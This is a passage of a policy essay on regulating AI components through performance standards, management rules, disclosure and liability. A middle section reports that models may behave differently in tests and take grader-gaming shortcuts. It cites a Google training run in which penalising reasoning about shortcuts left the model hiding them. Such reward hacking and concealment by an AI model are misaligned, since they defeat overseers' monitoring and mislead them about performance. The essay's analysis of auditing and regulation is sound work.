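4. In many cases, however, regulators are unlikely to develop clear enough tests for the algorithms themselves.

The last step doesn't rule out tests for algorithms, and Coglianese doesn't estimate how many cases "many" covers. The main evidence is that standard-setting bodies have tended to ask for "fair", "safe" or "explainable" algorithms, which gives a tester nothing to measure. Outside AI, New Zealand's performance standards for buildings were so vague that enforcement failed, according to the National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*.

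### The braking example

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum give AI-assisted car braking as an example of where a performance standard should work. They consider it reasonable to expect such a system to pass the same test as any other braking system. The test measures how the car brakes, so it would stay the same if engineers replaced the learned model with hand-written rules.

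This is a host-level standard, like the US test with the pedestrian dummy. Its success would show that a regulator can set a standard for the car, but not that it can set one for the pedestrian detector. The same is true of the larger system in Coglianese's third step.

However, Coglianese and Crum also accept performance tests for AI tools that support narrow, well-defined tasks, whether or not the tool is part of a larger system. This exception is wider than the one in the 2023 article, and it allows for component-level standards.

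### Objections

Some component-level standards already exist, such as the FIDO Alliance's limits for face matchers and the targets for IDx-DR. These examples are consistent with a claim about "many cases", but they weaken the requirement that the regulator be able to monitor, because outsiders did the testing. A regulator that relies on outsiders still needs some expertise. The US agency for offshore oil safety requires operators to hire independent auditors, and the National Academies point out that the agency must be able to evaluate both the auditors and the bodies that accredit them.

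Testing a whole system can be as hard as testing the model inside it, or harder. A legal research tool's citation checker is simple to test, but a host-level test would have to establish whether invented cases misled a judge. That could take months, and the answer might never become clear. Very rare failures are as hard to measure in a whole car as in its detector.

Coglianese is doubtful mainly because algorithms differ in design and use, and change over time. Even a single model can serve different purposes. Meta, for example, has said that its image classifiers may help one system flag harmful content and another recommend posts. A missed image matters far more in the first system, so one limit on misses would suit at most one of them. This is a reason not to set a single standard for all algorithms, but it doesn't rule out a separate standard for each function. Coglianese wants specialised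 agencies, rather than one AI regulator, to deal with AI in their own fields, and these agencies could write separate standards.

Coglianese and Crum also group rules that require an action with rules that require a measured result, calling both "guardrails". One of their examples is a ban on using race as a variable, which may fail because a model can learn to discriminate using postcodes instead. That is a good argument against prescribing how to build the model, but a limit on the difference in results between racial groups would catch the discrimination whichever variable caused it.

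Neither side has much comparative evidence. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University argues that well-crafted performance standards are often more effective and efficient than rules that prescribe a design. Several regulators and researchers at the 2002 workshop thought so too. But Coglianese and colleagues searched the literature and asked experts around the world, and found no systematic study that compared the two. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Coglianese still described the case for performance standards as largely theoretical.

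### How a product can pass and still cause harm

A clear and measurable standard may still fail. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* describes three ways in which this happens.

The first is fraud. Volkswagen evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years with software that recognised the official test and reduced emissions only during it. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, compare this with a 1998 case in which the US Environmental Protection Agency sued the leading makers of heavy-duty diesel engines. Those firms agreed to pay $83 million, while Volkswagen's judgment came to $14.7 billion.

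Firms can also obey the law while defeating its purpose, which Coglianese calls "teaching to the test". A limit specifies only what a firm must not exceed, so the firm will look for the cheapest way to stay within it, which may do little about the underlying problem.

In other cases the regulator overlooks something that matters, which Coglianese calls tunnel vision. US regulators once required medicine containers that children couldn't open. Many adults couldn't open them easily either, so some left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults be able to open the containers. The first US tests for air bags used dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed turned out to endanger children and smaller adults.

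The National Academies also describe the "streetlight effect", in which a regulator chooses a metric because it is easy to measure, even if it has little to do with the harm. This could happen if regulators used average precision to assess pedestrian detectors.

### Versions of these problems in machine learning

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the emissions test, but a learned model may come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, as the Fable 5.2 honeypot experiment suggests. Investigators would then find no instruction in the code to do this, and perhaps nobody to blame.

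Teaching to the test can be just as unintentional. Developers train language models on huge collections of text, which may include published test questions and their answers. Suppose a model can answer 70% of a certain kind of question, but 200 of the 1,000 questions in a public test were in its training data. If it gets all 200 right, its score is

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%

It would pass a limit of 75%, although it would get only about 70% of new questions right.

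A harder problem arises when developers train a model to improve an indicator of good behaviour. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs that the model is taking a shortcut, such as satisfying an automatic grader without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected this reasoning. The figures below come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

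| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who looked only at the model's words would have thought its behaviour had improved greatly. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number taken silently rose from about 11 to about 46.

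In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is. Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A regulator that limited how often a model may mention shortcuts would give developers a reason to apply such a penalty.

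### Remedies

Keeping test questions secret prevents most leaks, and regularly replacing some of the questions helps testers detect the rest. If the model in the example scored 76% on the old questions and 70% on 1,000 new ones of the same difficulty, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance, which seldom produces a difference of more than four points.

Paired metrics help when a firm could improve one result at the expense of another. The rule for medicine containers now covers both how well they keep children out and how easily adults can open them. Similarly, the FIDO Alliance limits both how often a biometric matcher accepts strangers and how often it rejects the owner.

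Because a pair of metrics still leaves some things unmeasured, the National Academies advise regulators to monitor some metrics outside the standard. Google's analysis shows the value of this, since features of the solutions revealed information that was not apparent from the model's text.

Checking a product in use can reveal that it behaves well only in tests. Researchers uncovered Volkswagen's excess emissions by measuring its cars on the road. An auditor could likewise examine a sample of an AI agent's real tasks. Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of test runs but in 5% of real tasks that offer a shortcut. If the auditor examines 300 such tasks and raises an alarm if the agent cheats in eight or more, the auditor has a 98% chance of catching the difference. An agent that also cheated in 1% of these real tasks would set off the alarm about 1% of the time.

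Getting caught also has to be expensive for the firm. The Mercatus Center advises regulators to consider large penalties where evasion is likely or would cause great harm. If a firm saves $10 million by evading a standard and has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $200 million for evasion to lose money on average. If the regulator raised that chance to 50%, a penalty above $20 million would be enough.

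### Eight conditions

These failures, together with Coglianese's two requirements, lead to a list of conditions for a component-level standard. To specify the outcome, a regulator needs:

- **A stable function.** The model does the same job in every product the standard covers, so testers know which errors to count.
- **Agreed ground truth.** Testers can find out the correct answer without relying on the model, and competent people would seldom disagree about it.
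- **A bounded domain.** The standard names the conditions in which the model has to work, and testers can sample them.
- **A known link to harm.** Improving the metric reduces the harm. The National Academies give the example of a limit on mercury from power plants, which works because researchers understand how mercury harms people and because power plants are a major source. A limit on how noisy factory equipment may be would be easy to check, but it would do little to prevent fires.

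To monitor the outcome, the regulator needs four more things:

- **A measurable interface.** Testers can control or record what goes into the component and what comes out.
- **Enough data.** The test contains enough independent cases to confirm the limit, including in the subgroups that matter.
- **Controlled updates.** The version in use is the version that passed, or a later one that has passed a suitable test of its own.
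- **Resistance to gaming.** A developer cannot easily raise the score without improving the model's real performance.

The table applies these conditions to four models.

| Condition | Face matcher in a phone | Pedestrian detector | Hiring ranker | General assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable function | Yes | Yes | Only within one type of job | No |
| Agreed ground truth | Yes; the laboratory knows who is who | Mostly; annotators disagree on some cases | No; nobody sees how rejected applicants would have done | Only for some tasks |
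| Bounded domain | Yes, with installation rules | Possible, but it contains many combinations | Possible for one employer and job | No |
| Known link to harm | Fairly clear | Depends on tracking and braking | Disputed, because measures of fairness conflict | Differs from one use to another |
| Measurable interface | Yes | Yes, except in end-to-end systems | Yes; applications in, ranking out | Yes, but results depend on the harness |
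| Enough data | Yes, for a limit of 1 in 10,000 | For a 7% miss rate, but not for one failure in a billion hours | At large employers | For common errors, but not for rare harms |
| Controlled updates | Yes, if the supplier must report changes | Yes, if every new version needs a test | Yes, if the employer fixes the version | Difficult; the model and harness both change often |
| Resistance to gaming | Good, though new kinds of fake appear | Good with secret recordings | Weak; a supplier can tune the ranker to the chosen measure | Weak; questions leak and models may recognise tests |

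The face matcher comes closest to meeting all eight conditions. The pedestrian detector meets most of them for moderate error rates. For very low error rates, a component-level standard can provide only part of the evidence.

A regulator can create some of the conditions that component standards need, though missing ground truth is much harder to fix. For example, the FDA narrowed IDx-DR's domain by restricting it to one camera. A law can require access to an interface, or require a new test after every update. If data are scarce, the regulator can set a looser limit that the available data can confirm, as long as the host system can tolerate the extra errors.

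Suppose a hiring ranker recommends 50 of 1,000 applicants, and 40 of those do well in the job. The employer knows that 80% of the recommendations were good, but not how many good applicants the ranker rejected. It found 40% of the good applicants if there were 60 among the other 950, but only about 6% if there were 600. To learn which is true, the employer would have to hire a random sample of the rejected applicants.

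Past hiring decisions are available but are a poor substitute. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after finding that it recommended a disproportionate number of men, a bias that Coglianese and Crum trace to training data in which most applicants were men. A ranker that copied such decisions perfectly would get a perfect score on a test that treated those decisions as correct.

A narrower standard for hiring rankers is still possible. Testers could change only the name on an application from a man's to a woman's and require the ranking to stay almost the same. This test needs no ground truth, but it would miss a ranker that penalises gaps in employment, which are more common among women. Testers could also compare the shares of men and women that the ranker recommends. These tests can detect some kinds of discrimination, but they can't show whether the ranker finds good employees.

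A general assistant can also have standards for a few specific problems. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulation could require a language model to give the details of a crisis hotline when someone asks how to harm themselves. A tester could count how often the model does so. The rule would cover only that risk, so they want the developer to keep looking for other risks.

### Testing the host instead

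A host-level standard needs neither access to the model nor ground truth for its outputs, so it can cover an end-to-end driving system. It also gives the manufacturer more options. According to the National Academies, US regulators cut the limit on one engine pollutant by nearly 90% in 2007, and most manufacturers then had to install catalytic converters because nothing else met the limit. A very strict limit on a detector could likewise leave only one workable design. Under a host-level limit, the carmaker could add a radar or reduce the car's speed instead.

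However, the carmaker can't run the host-level test until the car is nearly finished. If the car fails, the test may not show which part to fix. Even if the car passes, the detector's supplier has no certificate to show its next customer. In hiring, a host-level limit could apply to the people an employer hires. That would include the effect of interviews, but an employer could meet the limit by correcting a biased ranker's results by hand, and the ranker would remain biased at every other firm that uses it.

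### Rules about managing risk

Coglianese prefers management-based regulation where regulators can specify neither the method nor the result in advance. Coglianese and Crum compare it to a leash, which lets a dog explore but protects people only while someone holds the other end. The regulator may also require outside audits, simulated attacks on the model or incident reports.

The main advantage is that the firm must look for problems the regulator has not thought of. For example, Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of Uber's plan might have led to more testing at night, which could have prevented the crash in Tempe. More night testing alone might not have been enough, since the car's sensors had detected the woman in the dark. But a good reviewer could have asked how the software treated people outside crosswalks, what happened during the one-second delay and who was checking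 on the operators.

Some evidence suggests that such rules work in other industries. Coglianese and Crum cite a 2007 study by Lori Bennear, which found less toxic pollution in US states that required firms to plan how to prevent it. They also cite a 2017 study by Travis Minor and Matt Parrett, which linked a fall in foodborne illness to a rule that made juice producers plan for safety. Coglianese and Crum don't report how large the effects were, and neither result shows how well the approach would work for AI.

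Both studies also depended on a measurable outcome, pollution in one and illness in the other. Under management-based regulation, a regulator can check that an AI developer has a risk plan without measuring the model's errors, but someone must still measure harm later to find out whether such plans reduce it.

The effect may not last. The National Academies report that planning can turn into a paperwork exercise once firms have dealt with the easier problems. People in the offshore oil industry call this "pencil-whipping", meaning that the documents barely reflect what workers do. Firms can also evade these rules. Some small firms moved hazardous chemicals off-site, sometimes into unsafe storage, to stay below the amount at which the rules applied. An AI developer could similarly keep its training compute just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

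Judging a risk plan also takes more expertise than checking a number. The US offshore agency has about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities. They can carry out over 20,000 inspections a year, or about 160 each, because most inspections follow a checklist. British and Norwegian regulators, who review each operator's safety plan in detail, have relatively large staffs for fewer than 500 facilities. In Canada, a single audit of a pipeline operator's management system can take nearly a year. The US pipeline regulator has had trouble hiring and keeping suitable experts, partly because industry pays better, and an AI regulator would probably have even more trouble.

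Small firms may not welcome the freedom either. When the US pipeline regulator extended its risk-management rules to local gas companies, the rules covered hundreds of small companies. Many of these said they lacked the engineers to comply, and they preferred to be told what to do. A small firm that builds a product on someone else's language model could be in the same position, and a component certificate from the model's developer would save it some of the work.

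### Disclosure and liability

Disclosure rules require a firm to publish information and leave others to judge it. Several AI companies already publish "model cards", which describe a model, its data and its test results. Coglianese expects governments to require some disclosure, but doubts that one metric could cover all algorithms and uses.

Disclosure suits buyers who know what they need, such as a bank that can compare face matchers in NIST's results and set its own limit. It is less useful to job applicants, who can't choose an employer's ranker however much the supplier publishes. Firms that choose which results to disclose may select the flattering ones. Workshop participants also told Coglianese and colleagues about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm reads its own data so favourably that it sincerely believes a result a neutral analyst would reject.

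Reports of accidents and near misses could help regulators decide what to limit. The US offshore agency set up a confidential system for reporting near misses. According to the National Academies, the data could reveal measurable events closely linked to disasters, and the agency could then set limits on those events. AI regulators could use incident reports in the same way. If reports showed that most collisions followed at least half a second without a detection, a limit on such gaps would have a much clearer link to harm than a limit on the average miss rate.

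Liability needs no metric or routine inspections, and it can cover harms that nobody foresaw. It also gives the firm a reason to measure its own model's errors. But it only works if someone notices the harm and traces it to the firm. That is easier with a car crash than with a biased model, because a rejected applicant may never learn of the bias. Managers may also accept the risk of liability because they expect to leave before anything goes wrong, an attitude that the National Academies call "not in my term of office".

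Where liability depends on fault, a component-level standard and its assumptions about the host system can help a court decide whether the supplier or the carmaker was at fault.

### Targets that firms set themselves

These approaches often work best in combination. US pipeline rules, for example, limit pipe pressure, require operators to use a system that people can call before digging, and require a plan for preventing other damage. Coglianese and Crum accept such mixtures and expect companies under management-based rules to set some firm limits of their own.

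A regulator could require a numerical target but let the AI developer propose the number, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems. The developer knows more than the regulator about its model and customers, so it may be able to set a better target. But it also has a reason to choose an easy one, and may be tempted to relax it when a model is about to fail.

Regulators can reduce that risk by reviewing the target in advance. Under Britain's "safety case" system, an offshore operator must convince the regulator, before work begins, that its plan rests on rigorous analysis. Regulators could likewise require a developer to show how it derived its target from the host system and what it will do if the model fails. Once the regulator has accepted the target, an outside laboratory could test the model against it, and the developer could change the target only with the regulator's consent.

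Regulators disagree about how much detail to require. The US pipeline regulator has made its risk-management rules more specific over time because operators found them ambiguous and some had poor safety records. British and Norwegian regulators have avoided doing this for fear that firms would stop taking responsibility for safety. An AI regulator could specify the metric and test method, so that results are comparable, and let firms set the threshold at first.

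Over time, comparable results would show the regulator what is achievable. If three suppliers' detectors miss 4%, 5% and 6% of pedestrians under the same test, all three can meet a 6% limit. But Coglianese and colleagues distinguish limits based on what technology can achieve from limits based on acceptable risk. If the car needs a miss rate of 2% to be safe enough, all three detectors are inadequate, and the regulator should require a slower car, an additional sensor or a better detector before it sets a 6% limit.
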